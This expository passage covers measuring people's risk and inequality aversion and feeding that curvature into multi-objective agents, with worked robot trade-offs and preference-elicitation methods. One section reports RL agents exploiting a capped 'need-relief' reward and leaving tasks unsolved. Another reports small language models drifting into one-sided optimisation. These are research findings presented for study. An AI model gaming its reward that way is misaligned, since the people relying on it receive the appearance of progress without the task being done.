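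Confusion matters because random answers on a price list can look like the fourfold pattern. Suppose people value a 90% chance of $25 at exactly $22.50, but one in five of their answers is random, and the random answers average $12.50, the middle of the list. The average price is then $20.50, which implies an exponent of 0.53. For a 10% chance, the same errors raise the average price from $2.50 to $4.50, which implies an exponent of 1.34. The first exponent suggests strong risk aversion and the second suggests a taste for risk, although these people are risk-neutral.

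Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among participants with no comprehension errors, the average mirror price still deviates from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remains strong. He adds that the comprehension questions were meant to teach the participants, whose error rate fell sharply as they answered them. The critics maintained their position, and they attribute the correlation to noise as well in the revised abstract that Wu (2025) posted that July in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*.

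In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that the patterns can occur without risk but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky derived the theory from general principles of perception and never claimed that the behaviour it describes was rational. Wakker thinks complexity helps to explain probability weighting but does not replace it.

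The critics' evidence that many participants were confused is convincing. But it doesn't explain why people who answered every question correctly still tended to misprice mirrors in the same direction, so some of the pattern probably comes from the difficulty of the task. For a system that learns curvature, the two sides differ less than their argument suggests, because Simonsohn and Oprea agree that measurement error can be mistaken for probability weighting and that earlier experimenters paid too little attention to this error.

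A system can guard against this by asking for simple choices, where random answers pull the results towards an even split rather than the middle of a price list. It can also include a few mirrors as a control. If an owner values a 90% chance of $25 at $18 and its mirror at $20, only $2 of the $4.50 shortfall from the expected value is attributable to risk. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) makes a similar correction by subtracting a penalty for complexity from each gamble's expected utility. Without such a penalty, a dislike of complicated gambles could appear as curvature in the fitted model.

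### From small stakes to large ones

Even perfectly reliable answers about small gambles can mislead a system about large ones. The economist Matthew Rabin showed this in 2000 using a hypothetical person who, at any level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110.

Refusing means this person values the next $110 less than the last $100. If each dollar is worth no more than the one before it, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most 100/110, or 91%, of a dollar at the bottom. The value of a dollar therefore falls by at least 9% for every additional $210 of wealth. After $21,000, it has fallen to less than a ten-thousandth of its original value. At that rate even an unlimited gain is worth little, and Rabin proved that the person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum.

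The same thing can happen to the robot's owner. Suppose a warehouse moves 10,000 bottles a week, and its owner refuses an even chance of moving 100 fewer or 110 more. A power function of the weekly total fits this refusal only if its exponent is about −8 or lower. An agent fitted to this one cautious answer would therefore refuse an even chance of losing 900 bottles or gaining any number.

Rabin's result assumes that the person refuses the small gamble at every level of wealth and that utility depends only on total wealth. Few people would knowingly accept the conclusion, so at least one assumption must be wrong for people who refuse such gambles. Rabin thought loss aversion explained these refusals better, because a loss-averse person can refuse the small gamble and still accept a generous large one. To learn curvature, a system should therefore ask about stakes as large as those the agent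 will face. Wakker and Deneffe also chose large outcomes, because utility is almost a straight line over small ranges.

### Leaky buckets

Economists measure dislike of imbalance without gambles with leaky-bucket questions. A person decides whether to move money from someone rich to someone poor when part of it is lost in the transfer. The largest loss they accept shows how much they care about equality.

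This works like the exchange rate of a power mean. If the rich person has twice the income of the poor one, someone who weights both equally and has exponent p accepts a small transfer as long as at least $2^{p-1}$ of each dollar reaches the poor person. At p = 1, they accept no leak. At p = 0, they accept losing up to half the money, and at p = −1, up to three quarters. Economists usually report 1 − p and call it inequality aversion.

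Amiel, Creedy and Hurn put such questions to students in 1999 and found little inequality aversion, with medians between about 0.1 and 0.2. Later estimates are much more varied. Pirttilä and Uusitalo surveyed the Finnish public in 2010 with a leaky-bucket question and a question about which distribution of wages people preferred. In 2017, Robson and colleagues asked members of the English public about inequalities in health. Translated into p, the approximate results are:

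| Estimate | p | Leak accepted at twice the income or health |
|---|---|---|
| Amiel and colleagues, leaky bucket | 0.8 to 0.9 | 7 to 13% |
| Pirttilä and Uusitalo, leaky bucket | above 0.5 | below 29% |
| Pirttilä and Uusitalo, wage distributions | below −2 | above 87% |
| Robson and colleagues, health | −10 | over 99% |

The two Finnish estimates come from the same survey, so changing only the question's wording moved p from above 0.5 to below −2. The rushing and steady robots score equally at p = 0.5, so an agent that learned from the bucket question would rush, and one that learned from the wage question would go steadily.

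Answers to questions about distributions can also reflect attitudes to risk, because people may imagine not knowing which place in the distribution they would get. Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman separated dislike of risk from dislike of inequality in 2005 by asking students to choose a society for an imaginary grandchild. When the grandchild's income was uncertain, the median answers implied an exponent between −1 and −2. When the students knew what the grandchild would earn and only the equality of the society varied, many still gave up some of that income for more equality. This suggests that people's dislike of imbalance is not just dislike of risk.

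All these estimates concern income or health shared among people, so an owner's p for a robot's speed and care could lie anywhere in this range or outside it.

### Whether agents should copy human attitudes to risk

An agent might have reason not to adopt its owner's attitude to risk, even if a system could measure that attitude accurately. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma) argues that whether the agent should adopt it depends on whom the agent acts for.

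Thoma considers an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Every life counts the same, so diminishing value gives no reason to prefer the first accident. Thoma thinks that many people would still choose it, and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral. An agent that replaces a human coordinator and acts on that person's behalf should therefore be able to make the same choice.

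The system's designer is in a different position, because the design settles many such choices at once. Over 100 independent emergencies, always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Caution in each emergency almost certainly saves fewer people overall, so Thoma argues that an agent acting for designers or regulators should be risk neutral.

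She finds the same conflict when a self-driving car can either stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay, to avoid any chance of killing two people. Across 100,000 such situations, staying would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes would kill 200.

Thoma's argument concerns only the curvature that remains after accounting for diminishing value. A fleet operator who accepts it would stop penalizing results for being variable, but could still value the same increase in speed more for a slow robot than for a fast one. The argument also gives no reason to ignore a dislike of imbalance between objectives.

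The standard approach in AI does not allow for the cautious coordinator. Russell and Norvig's textbook defines a rational agent as one that maximises its expected performance, which makes it risk-neutral in whatever the performance measure counts. As Thoma reads him, Wolkenstein holds that a reasonable response to a dilemma is the same whether one driver faces it or a regulator decides thousands of cases. Thoma replies that both attitudes seem reasonable from each party's position, and that neither party is inconsistent, since they face different choices.

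People also disagree about who should decide how cautious an agent is. Supporters of personal ethics settings want users to decide questions on which reasonable people disagree, and Thoma thinks this also favours letting users choose their agents' level of caution. Gogoll and Müller object that if everyone chooses a selfish setting for their car, everyone can end up worse off than if a single setting were mandatory. But in Thoma's examples, one agent's choice doesn't change the results of another's, so a cautious user gains nothing from a mandatory setting.

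These unreliable measurements complicate Thoma's advice for agents that act for users. If Oprea is right, much of the caution in people's answers is a mistake, and he argues that policy should not accommodate it. Wakker would first correct the answers for probability weighting and loss aversion, then respect the preferences that remain. For cases where a user's attitude is unknown, Thoma mentions Lara Buchak's principle of adopting the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Because lottery choices are such a noisy measure, following this principle could make an agent far more cautious than its user.

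The argument for neutrality holds only if the many choices are independent. Cars or rescue centres with the same software can all misjudge a situation in the same way. In the extreme case, the rescue at the second accident succeeds in all 100 emergencies or in none. The designer then chooses between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 300 or nobody. This is the coordinator's choice with a hundred times as many lives at stake.

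## What a wrong curvature does to the agent's choices

In the Finnish survey, one question implied a p above 0.5 and another a p below −2. Such a gap hardly matters if all the available policies score about the same on speed and care. But if the agent can trade speed for care freely, the gap can determine whether the agent breaks nearly all the bottles.

### Dividing an hour of practice

The simplest case is a robot with one hour of practice to divide between speed and care. Each score equals the share of the hour that goes into it, so the two scores, $x_1$ and $x_2$, add up to 1. At the best split, the robot gains nothing by moving a minute from one objective to the other, so the exchange rate between them must be 1:

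$$\frac{w_1}{w_2}\left(\frac{x_1}{x_2}\right)^{p-1} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{x_1}{x_2} = \left(\frac{w_1}{w_2}\right)^{1/(1-p)}.$$

This holds for any p below 1. At p = 1 the exchange rate never changes, so the robot spends the whole hour on the objective with more weight.

The table gives the best split for weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on care. The last column compares the owner's utility with the best attainable if the owner's true p is 0. A 20% loss is as bad for the owner as a 20% cut in both scores.

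| p the robot uses | Share of the hour on speed | Utility lost if the owner's p is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 50% | 2% |
| −1 | 55% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 60% | none |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 62% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Nearly all the damage comes from values of p close to 1. The robot can use the minimum, or a p of 0.5, and the owner will barely notice. But a robot with p = 0.9, which still has some curvature, behaves almost like one with a weighted sum. Differentiating the formula shows why:

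$$\frac{d}{dp} \ln\frac{x_1}{x_2} = \frac{\ln (w_1/w_2)}{(1-p)^2}.$$

A small error in p shifts the log of the ratio 100 times as much at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.

Low curvature also magnifies errors in the weights, because their ratio is raised to the power 1/(1 − p). Suppose the owner weights the objectives equally, so the robot should spend half the hour on speed, but it has learned weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for the other objective. It then spends 55% of the hour on speed at p = −1, which is close to the right split, but 98% at p = 0.9, which leaves almost no time for the other objective.

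### When one objective is easier to improve

Few robots find all their goals equally easy. If an hour of practice adds $k$ points to speed but only one point to care, a robot that spends a share $s$ of the hour on speed scores $(ks,\ 1-s)$. With equal weights, the best split is

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = k^{\,p/(1-p)}.$$

The results for k = 10 are:

| p the robot uses | Share of the hour on speed | Speed | Care | Utility lost if the owner's p is 0 |
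|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 9% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 43% |
| −1 | 24% | 2.40 | 0.76 | 15% |
| 0 | 50% | 5.00 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.5 | 91% | 9.09 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 99.9999999% | 10.00 | 0.000000001 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 100% | 10.00 | 0 | 100% |

The robot with p = 0.9 gives up nearly all its care to double its speed. The robot that uses the minimum gives up more than four fifths of its speed to raise care from 0.50 to 0.91. A wrong curvature causes both trade-offs, which are extreme by this owner's standards.

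This owner loses the same amount under the minimum as under p = 0.5, because the exponent p/(1 − p) is −1 for the minimum and 1 for p = 0.5. The exponent can't go below −1, but it rises without limit as p approaches 1. For any given k, the owner's loss from too much curvature is therefore limited, while the loss from too little can be total. The limit rises with k, and at k = 100 the owner loses 80% under the minimum.

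### Why the sign of p matters

As speed gets easier to improve, a robot with a positive p shifts its effort towards speed until almost nothing is left for care. At p = 0 the split doesn't depend on k, so care always gets half the hour. A robot with a negative p moves effort from speed to care, because a little practice now gives it all the speed it needs.

A positive p therefore always allows near-total sacrifice if k is large enough, but the k required varies enormously:

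| p | k at which speed gets 99% of the hour |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 96 million |
| 0 or below | none |

The curvature p determines how much a single objective can add to the total. When p is positive, the power mean grows without limit as speed rises, even if care is zero. When p is negative, the lower score limits the total. For example, with equal weights and p = −1, utility can't exceed twice the care score, however fast the robot is. The same kind of upper limit on utility makes the cautious gambler in Rabin's argument refuse a bet no matter how large the prize.

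At p = 0, enough speed can make up for any loss of care short of a total one, but the speed needed rises steeply as care approaches zero. Suppose an owner weights speed and care equally, and the robot scores 4 on both. The owner would let care fall to 0.04 if speed rose to 8 at p = 1, to 14 at p = 1/2, or to 400 at p = 0. At p = −1, no speed would be enough.

For an ordinary robot, the difference between p = 0 and p = 0.2 is minor. If the owner's p is 0 and the robot uses 0.2, the owner loses 4% at k = 10. The loss rises to 66% at k = 1,000,000, so the sign of p becomes important for an agent capable enough to find enormous gains on one objective. A somewhat mistaken p can bring back extreme trade-offs if it is positive, the owner's p is not, and the Pareto front extends far enough. Cross and colleagues' theorem left this possibility open.

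### Which error costs more

Whether too little curvature is worse than too much depends on the owner. The next table gives the utility lost for five owners and five robots, again with equal weights and k = 10:

| Owner's p | Robot uses 1 | Robot uses 0.5 | Robot uses 0 | Robot uses −1 | Robot uses −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 8% | 45% | 68% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 9% | none | 21% | 47% | 67% |
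| 0 | 100% | 43% | none | 15% | 43% |
| −1 | 100% | 84% | 21% | none | 21% |
| −∞ | 100% | 90% | 45% | 16% | none |

Owners with a p of 0 or below lose all their utility when the agent maximizes a weighted sum, because their utility is zero whenever one score is zero. Still, adding curvature isn't always the safer choice for a designer in doubt. The owner with p = 0.5 loses only 9% under the weighted sum but 67% under the minimum. This owner dislikes imbalance, yet would much rather have a fast, clumsy robot than one that is mediocre at everything.

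A system that fits the weights and p together can also hide the error. With both included, the formula for the best split becomes

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \left(\frac{w_1}{w_2}\right)^{1/(1-p)} k^{\,p/(1-p)}.$$

At k = 10, a robot with p = 0.5 and a weight of 0.24 on speed spends half the hour on speed. An owner with p = 0 and equal weights would want the same split, so watching the robot would not reveal the error. If the owner then fits a better gripper that makes care as easy to improve as speed, k drops to 1. The robot now spends only 9% of the hour on speed, and the owner loses 43%.

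### Fronts that soften the error

These calculations exaggerate the usual danger because they assume that every minute of practice is as productive as the last, which makes the Pareto front a straight line. Practice usually has diminishing returns, so the front bulges outward and even an agent that maximizes a weighted sum can choose a compromise.

If the score on each objective is the square root of the share of the hour spent on it, the exponent in the first formula changes from 1/(1 − p) to 1/(1 − p/2). With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a robot that maximizes a weighted sum then spends 69% of the hour on speed instead of 100%. An owner whose p is 0 then loses 1% of utility instead of all of it.

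When speed is ten times as easy to improve, the softening is weaker and helps only the weighted sum. With equal weights, the same owner now loses 56% under the weighted sum instead of 100%. Under the minimum, the owner also loses 56%, up from 43% on the straight front. The first minutes of practice are now the most productive, but a robot that uses the minimum spends only 1% of its hour on speed, so it misses large gains in speed that would have meant giving up very little care.

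A hard limit on one objective can also help. If a building's rules cap the robot's speed score at 7, a robot that maximizes a weighted sum reaches the cap after 70% of the hour and spends the rest on care, since more speed no longer adds to its score. It scores (7, 0.3), and the owner with p = 0 loses 8%. The cap doesn't help a robot that maximizes the minimum, because its speed score stays far below 7 anyway.

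When the robot has only a few policies to choose from, a wrong p may not matter, as with the five policies between crawling and racing. It can matter if (9, 1) and (4, 4) are the only options, but an owner whose p is close to the tie at 1/2 doesn't lose much. If the owner's p is 0.4 and the robot uses 0.6, the robot rushes and the owner loses 5%.

Kim and colleagues, who warned in their work on the social welfare frontier that small changes in p can lead to very different policies, also prove that the loss from a small error is limited. If the agent uses $p$ and the true exponent is a higher number $q$, the loss in utility is at most

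$$(q - p)\, U H \kappa \ln \kappa.$$

Here $U$ is the largest reward the agent can get in one step on any objective, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\kappa$ is $U$ divided by the smallest reward. The proof idea also applies to the opposite error, because it depends only on how fast a power mean can change with $p$.

For a single step with scores between 4 and 5, an error of 0.2 in p lowers utility by at most 0.28. For scores between 1 and 9, the same formula gives a limit of 36, which is useless because utility can't exceed 9. The limit grows without bound as the smallest reward approaches zero, and the worst losses in the practice examples also occur where a score is close to zero.

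Their experiments suggest that using the wrong exponent does limited harm on many fronts. In each of three problems, they took one policy chosen for a negative exponent and tested it at other exponents up to 1. Across those exponents, it achieved at least 92% of the best attainable utility in a programme of health calls to mothers in India, 71% in simulated disaster relief and 66% in a simulated taxi service. The agents chose from fixed sets of trained policies, so an agent that could search for new ones might reach more extreme parts of the front.

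### Curved rules and badly scaled scores

The soft maximin experiments test how curvature performs when the agent receives scores on the wrong scale. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) give the most detailed results in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, an earlier version of their article on soft maximin. They used four small grid worlds, each with one score for the task and one for the agent's impact on its surroundings.

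Two of the four worlds use the corridor where the agent carries bottles. Dropped bottles break in one of them, while in the other the agent can pick them up again. In the third, named after the puzzle game Sokoban, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can get past it fastest by pushing it into a corner, where it stays stuck, or more slowly by moving it in a way that can be undone. In the fourth, the agent can take 10 moves to walk around a corridor, 6 to go through two doors and leave them open, or 8 to go through and close them behind it.

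The researchers judged the agents by a hidden score that subtracts a penalty from the task score, such as 50 points for a bottle left on the floor or 10 for an open door. They compared several rules:

- The weighted sum adds the task and impact scores with equal weights.
- SFELLA, short for split-function exp-log loss aversion, is the function that applies a logarithm to positive scores and an exponential penalty to negative ones.
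- SEBA, or squared-error based alignment, leaves the task score alone and replaces the impact score by minus its square.
- Thresholded lexicographic ordering, which Vamplew and colleagues had used in the same worlds, first brings the impact score up to a set threshold and only then considers the task.

Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every run 100 times. They also multiplied either the task score or the impact score by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100. These are some of the average hidden scores during learning:

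| World | Change to the scores | Weighted sum | SFELLA | Thresholded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | none | 1.48 | 6.54 | 1.81 |
| | task × 100 | 1.35 | 6.40 | 1.81 |
| | impact × 100 | 6.05 | −3.49 | −0.48 |
| Doors | none | −0.47 | 4.38 | 3.87 |
| | impact × 0.1 | −0.52 | 8.29 | −0.63 |
| | impact × 100 | 3.95 | 2.73 | 2.82 |
| Sokoban | none | −14.97 | −10.29 | 10.76 |
| | impact × 10 | −14.95 | 10.92 | 10.72 |
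| | impact × 100 | 10.86 | 3.76 | 10.49 |
| Unbreakable bottles | none | 28.76 | 27.99 | 27.09 |
| | impact × 100 | 27.42 | 18.67 | 14.60 |

Concavity helped most when the task score was too large compared with the impact score. With breakable bottles, SFELLA did equally well whether the task score was at its original size or a hundred times larger, while the weighted sum failed in both cases. SFELLA's performance held up because its logarithm greatly shrinks the difference, turning a task score of 40 into 3.7 and a score of 4,000 into 8.3.

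Multiplying the impact score by 100 reversed the result, and the weighted sum beat SFELLA in all four worlds. SFELLA turns an impact of −1 into −1.7, but it turns −100 into a number with 44 digits. An agent facing that penalty has almost no reason to risk carrying bottles. SFELLA leaves an impact of −0.01 almost unchanged, so the agent ignores it much as an agent using the weighted sum does.

The scoring also favours the weighted sum, because the hidden score is itself a weighted sum in which a unit of impact is worth 10 to 50 units of the task. A weighted sum with the right weights should therefore do well, and with breakable bottles it did. It scored 6.05 when the impact score was a hundred times larger and 6.01 when the task score was a hundred times smaller, since its choices depend only on the ratio between the two. SFELLA scored −3.49 and 5.51 in the same two cases. In these worlds,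 curvature protected against wrong weights but could considerably lower the score when the weights were roughly right.

SFELLA failed in Sokoban at the original scale, but multiplying the impact score by 10 fixed this. The thresholded rule did well there without any change, although Vamplew and colleagues had tuned its threshold to these worlds. With rescaled impact scores, SFELLA did significantly better than the thresholded rule in 6 of 16 cases and significantly worse in 2, according to the table in this version. The later journal article reports 5 and 2, respectively.

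At the original scale, SEBA performed almost the same as the weighted sum, because squaring a penalty of 1 leaves it at 1. SEBA is also designed for impact scores that are never positive, but these worlds reward an agent for undoing damage. If picking up a dropped bottle earns 1 point, SEBA turns that into −1, the same score as for dropping it.

The thresholded rule had trouble with breakable bottles for another reason. Early in learning, an agent makes many random moves, so any attempt to finish the job risks dropping a bottle. Because the task doesn't count under this rule until the impact is acceptable, some agents stopped making progress and recovered only thousands of episodes later. By the end of training, agents delivered the bottles equally well under both rules, so SFELLA's advantage was that its agents made fewer mistakes while learning.

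That advantage disappeared when Smith and colleagues applied SFELLA to each reward as it arrived instead of to the agent's estimate of the total. Two penalties of 1 add up to −3.4 when each is transformed separately, but their total of −2 becomes −6.4 when transformed as a whole. The agent no longer beat the thresholded rule in the world with breakable bottles and did much worse in the world with doors. A designer can therefore choose the right curve and still get unwanted behaviour by applying it at the wrong stage.

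Another experiment by Smith and colleagues shows the harm of too much curvature. The agent needed food and drink and could also collect gold. An older rule gives each score x a utility of −e^(−x), so positive scores can add almost nothing. When the researchers made gold 16 times as valuable, an agent with this rule spent 40 of its last 5,000 steps collecting it. An agent with SFELLA spent 258, but got slightly less food and drink. Beyond a certain point, agents with the older rule visited the gold less often as it became more valuable.

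Rescaling the scores in these experiments is only a proxy for an error in learning preferences, because no person expressed a preference and the researchers chose the factors, from 0.01 to 100, for convenience. Rescaling also changes both how much an objective counts and how sharply SFELLA bends. Under a power mean it would have changed only the effective weights, so the results don't show what an error in p alone would do.

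### Penalties for uneven rewards and capped signals

*RVPO* (2026) uses another curved function in training language models, to prevent what it calls constraint neglect, where a model trained on the average of several rewards learns to ignore some of them. It adds a penalty for uneven rewards based on the LogSumExp function. The standard soft minimum of this type, for n rewards, is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\beta r_i}\right).$$

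The exponential mean, −(1/β) log of the average of exp(−β × score), is close to the average minus β/2 times the variance when β is small, and approaches the minimum when β is large. β therefore controls how strongly the agent favours balanced scores, as p does in a power mean. The steady robot, (4, 4), ranks above the rushing one, (9, 1), once β is above about 0.13. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change that threshold, but multiplying every score by 10 lowers it to 0.013. Power means have the opposite weakness, because multiplying every score by 10 doesn't change their rankings but adding 10 can.

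Limiting how much a reward can add does not stop an agent from exploiting it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, received a reward signal for relieving their needs, with a provable cap on the total they could earn from it. In both tasks, the agents still ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it would have earned more at every setting tested. Adding a modest penalty for resetting the signal restored the intended behaviour. This weakens one of the arguments for curvature, that diminishing returns reduce the damage from a flawed measure, because the agents exploited a reward that was easy to get even though it was capped.

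### Language models that stop balancing

An agent can also be given the right utility function and still act on a different one. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this with two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In one test, the model divided up to 10 units of harvest between two goals at each of 100 steps. The reward for each goal had diminishing returns, and the model could see its rewards after every step. The best strategy was to keep the two totals about equal.

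Both models often began well and then put everything into one goal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its harvest fairly evenly at first, shifted towards the first goal one unit at a time, and harvested only for that goal from step 11. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint that balance was necessary improved results considerably, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

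By the geometric mean, those runs are worth 407 and 372, compared with 615 for an even split of the same total. But their average scores on the two goals are about 601 and 630, which looks nearly balanced. Averaging hides a collapse if some runs favour one goal and some the other, as with the car that alternates between speed and comfort, so an evaluator who applies the SER criterion would see nothing wrong. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta recommend reading individual runs for this reason in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*.

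In a second test, the models had to keep two quantities near their targets, with too much being as bad as too little. Both models largely succeeded when there was only one quantity, but with two they often overshot one of them massively. In one run, GPT-4o mini increased its consumption of one quantity by 5 units at a time until it was consuming 325 in a single step and was almost 11,000 above the target.

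Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that developers train language models on weighted sums of objectives instead of concave functions. They didn't test this, and it fits the results only partly. In the harvest test, a plain sum of the two totals is the same for every way of dividing the 10 units, so it creates no incentive to abandon an even split. A weighted sum also doesn't explain consumption far beyond a target, because overshooting lowers the reward even for that quantity alone. They also suggest that the models increasingly copy their own recent actions, which better fits the gradual slide and the constant increments.

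The study covered only two models from 2024, with ten runs each per test. Far more capable models have since replaced them, so we can't infer from it how current models would do. Still, it shows that measuring an owner's curvature correctly and describing it to an agent is not enough, and someone also has to check the agent's behaviour over a long run.

### Putting human estimates into the agent

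In the experiments of Smith and colleagues, Pihlakas and Kuriakose, and Kim and colleagues, the researchers set the curvature themselves. None of them estimated it from people's answers and then gave the estimate to an agent. The formula for dividing an hour of practice gives a rough idea of what would happen. With equal weights and speed ten times as easy to improve as care, the estimates from the leaky-bucket literature would lead to these robots:

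| Source of the estimate | p | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amiel and colleagues, leaky bucket | 0.8 | 10.0 | 0.0001 |
| Pirttilä and Uusitalo, leaky bucket | 0.5 | 9.1 | 0.09 |
| Pirttilä and Uusitalo, wage distributions | −2 | 1.8 | 0.82 |
| Robson and colleagues, health | −10 | 1.1 | 0.89 |

The two middle rows use the closest pair of values that the Finnish answers allow, but changing the question still makes the robot nine times as careful and cuts its speed by four fifths. The questions weren't about robots, so the table is better evidence of how large the measurement problem is than of what any owner wants.

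Better questions would greatly reduce the loss. If the weights are known and an owner whose true p is 0 misstates the exchange rate at (9, 1) by a factor of two, the estimate of p is off by about 0.3. That error reduces utility by 11% if the estimate is too high and by 3% if it is too low.

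## Acting well when the curvature remains uncertain

Even after good questions, a range of exponents p will fit the owner's answers. An agent that acts only on the most likely p serves the owner poorly if the true p requires a very different policy. The agent can instead look for a policy that does acceptably well under every p that is still possible.

### One policy for several possible owners

The robot in the earlier example has an hour to practice, and practice improves its speed ten times as fast as its care. If it spends a share s of the hour on speed, it scores (10s, 1 − s). The owner weights the objectives equally, and the answers so far leave −1, 0 and 0.5 as possible values of p. The best splits for these values spend 24%, 50% and 91% of the hour on speed, respectively.

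The equal split achieves at least about 79% of the best attainable utility whichever p is right, while the other two splits achieve only 53% and 16% in their worst cases. No other split has a better worst case, because spending more time on speed would lower utility for the owner with p = −1, and spending less would lower it for the owner with p = 0.5.

The equal split also limits the loss for other values of p. It gives the robot half the highest attainable speed and half the highest attainable care. No policy can beat (10, 1), which combines both maxima, and halving both scores halves any power mean. The owner therefore gets at least half the best attainable utility, whatever p and the weights are. This argument holds only if half the effort on each objective earns at least half its maximum score. It fails if the robot can only choose between (10, 0) and (0, 1), unless it can alternate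 between them and the owner judges average scores.

### Minimax regret

The usual way to make such a choice is to minimise the largest possible regret. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, define this in three steps. Let $U$ be the set of utility functions that fit the answers so far. Then

$$R(x, x') = \max_{u \in U}\,[u(x') - u(x)], \qquad MR(x) = \max_{x'} R(x, x'), \qquad x^* = \arg\min_x MR(x).$$

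The pairwise regret $R(x, x')$ is the most the owner could lose by getting $x$ instead of $x'$. The maximum regret $MR(x)$ is the largest pairwise regret of $x$ over all the alternatives $x'$, and the minimax-regret choice $x^*$ is the option with the smallest maximum regret.

Measuring regret as a difference rather than a percentage changes the recommendation. With an equal split, an owner with p = 0.5 loses 0.58 and an owner with p = −1 loses 0.25. If the robot spends 59% of the hour on speed, both lose 0.39, and no split has a lower maximum loss. The owner with p = 0.5 affects this result more because their best attainable utility is 2.75, compared with 1.15 for the owner with p = −1.

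Regret is a difference between utilities, so regrets under different values of p are comparable only if all the utilities have the same units. Power means do, because each equals the score that would be as good as the actual outcome if both objectives had it. For example, the equal split scores (5, 0.5), which is as good as (0.91, 0.91) if p = −1 and (2.17, 2.17) if p = 0.5. A regret of 0.39 is therefore always equivalent to losing 0.39 points on each objective, starting from an outcome where both have the same score.

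The weighted sum of $r_i^{\,p}/p$ lacks this property because its units depend on p. If an engineer multiplied every score by 100, regrets computed from this sum would shrink to a hundredth of their size at p = −1 and grow tenfold at p = 0.5, and this rescaling alone could change the robot's policy.

### Asking until the worst loss is tolerable

In regret-based elicitation, the system computes the maximum regret of its best choice and stops if this is below a tolerance. Otherwise it asks the question that should reduce the regret most, discards the utility functions that conflict with the answer, and repeats the process. Braziunas and Boutilier find a useful question by looking at the current recommendation and the alternative that would make the owner regret it most.

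In the example, the recommended robot, (5.9, 0.41), reaches its maximum regret of 0.39 against two alternatives: (9.1, 0.09), which is best if p = 0.5, and (2.4, 0.76), which is best if p = −1. Suppose the system asks the owner to compare the recommended robot with (9.1, 0.09). Only an owner with p = 0.5 prefers the faster robot, so choosing it would show that p = 0.5. Choosing the recommended robot would leave p = −1 and p = 0 as possibilities, and a robot that spends 36% of the hour on speed would then have a maximum regret of 0.07. Asking about (2.4, 0.76) would be less useful, since one answer would leave a maximum regret of 0.17.

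With a tolerance of 0.1, the system can therefore stop after one answer. That answer may not determine whether p is −1 or 0, but the difference no longer matters much for this choice.

Braziunas and Boutilier tested the approach on simulated users choosing a rental car, with 26 attributes and 61 billion possible configurations. Maximum regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Their utility function is a sum over overlapping groups of attributes, so it can represent a dislike of imbalance within a group but not between attributes that share no group. Simple comparisons worked well for about the first ten questions. After that, it worked better to ask whether the user would prefer an outcome to a gamble, and the answers to such questions depend on how people treat probabilities.

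*RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) extends regret-based questioning to ordered weighted averages and Choquet integrals. On route-planning problems with 300 cities and seven objectives, the method needed at most 25 questions. The method requires a utility function that is linear in its parameters, which a power mean is not. A system could get round this by considering a list of values of p, as in the example, but its guarantee would then cover only those values.

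Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, plan for the least helpful answers possible. They apply their method to housing policy in Los Angeles, where more than 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and fewer than 23,000 homes had become available in a year. The system asks the housing agency to compare allocation policies that differ in fairness, efficiency and ease of interpretation. The best questions depended on whether the system was minimising worst-case regret or maximising worst-case utility, so a designer has to choose the criterion before asking any questions.

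### When an answer is wrong

According to *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015), minimax regret guarantees bounds on the quality of the result. But the guarantee holds only while the true utility function remains in the set of candidate utility functions, and one wrong answer from the user can remove it.

Suppose the owner's p is 0.5 but the owner mistakenly chooses (5.9, 0.41) over (9.1, 0.09). The system then rules out p = 0.5, has the robot spend 36% of the hour on speed, and reports a maximum regret of 0.07. The owner's actual regret is 0.94. Under the logistic choice model with τ = 3.5, this owner would make that mistake 37% of the time, because the owner finds the two robots almost equally good.

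As when learning weights, a system can lower the probability of a utility function instead of discarding it. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, replace pairwise regret with its expected value:

$$PER(x, x') = \int \max\{0,\; u_w(x') - u_w(x)\}\, P(w)\, dw,$$

where $P(w)$ is the current probability density over the unknown parameters. The system recommends the option whose largest expected regret is smallest, asks the user to compare it with its strongest challenger, and updates the probabilities.

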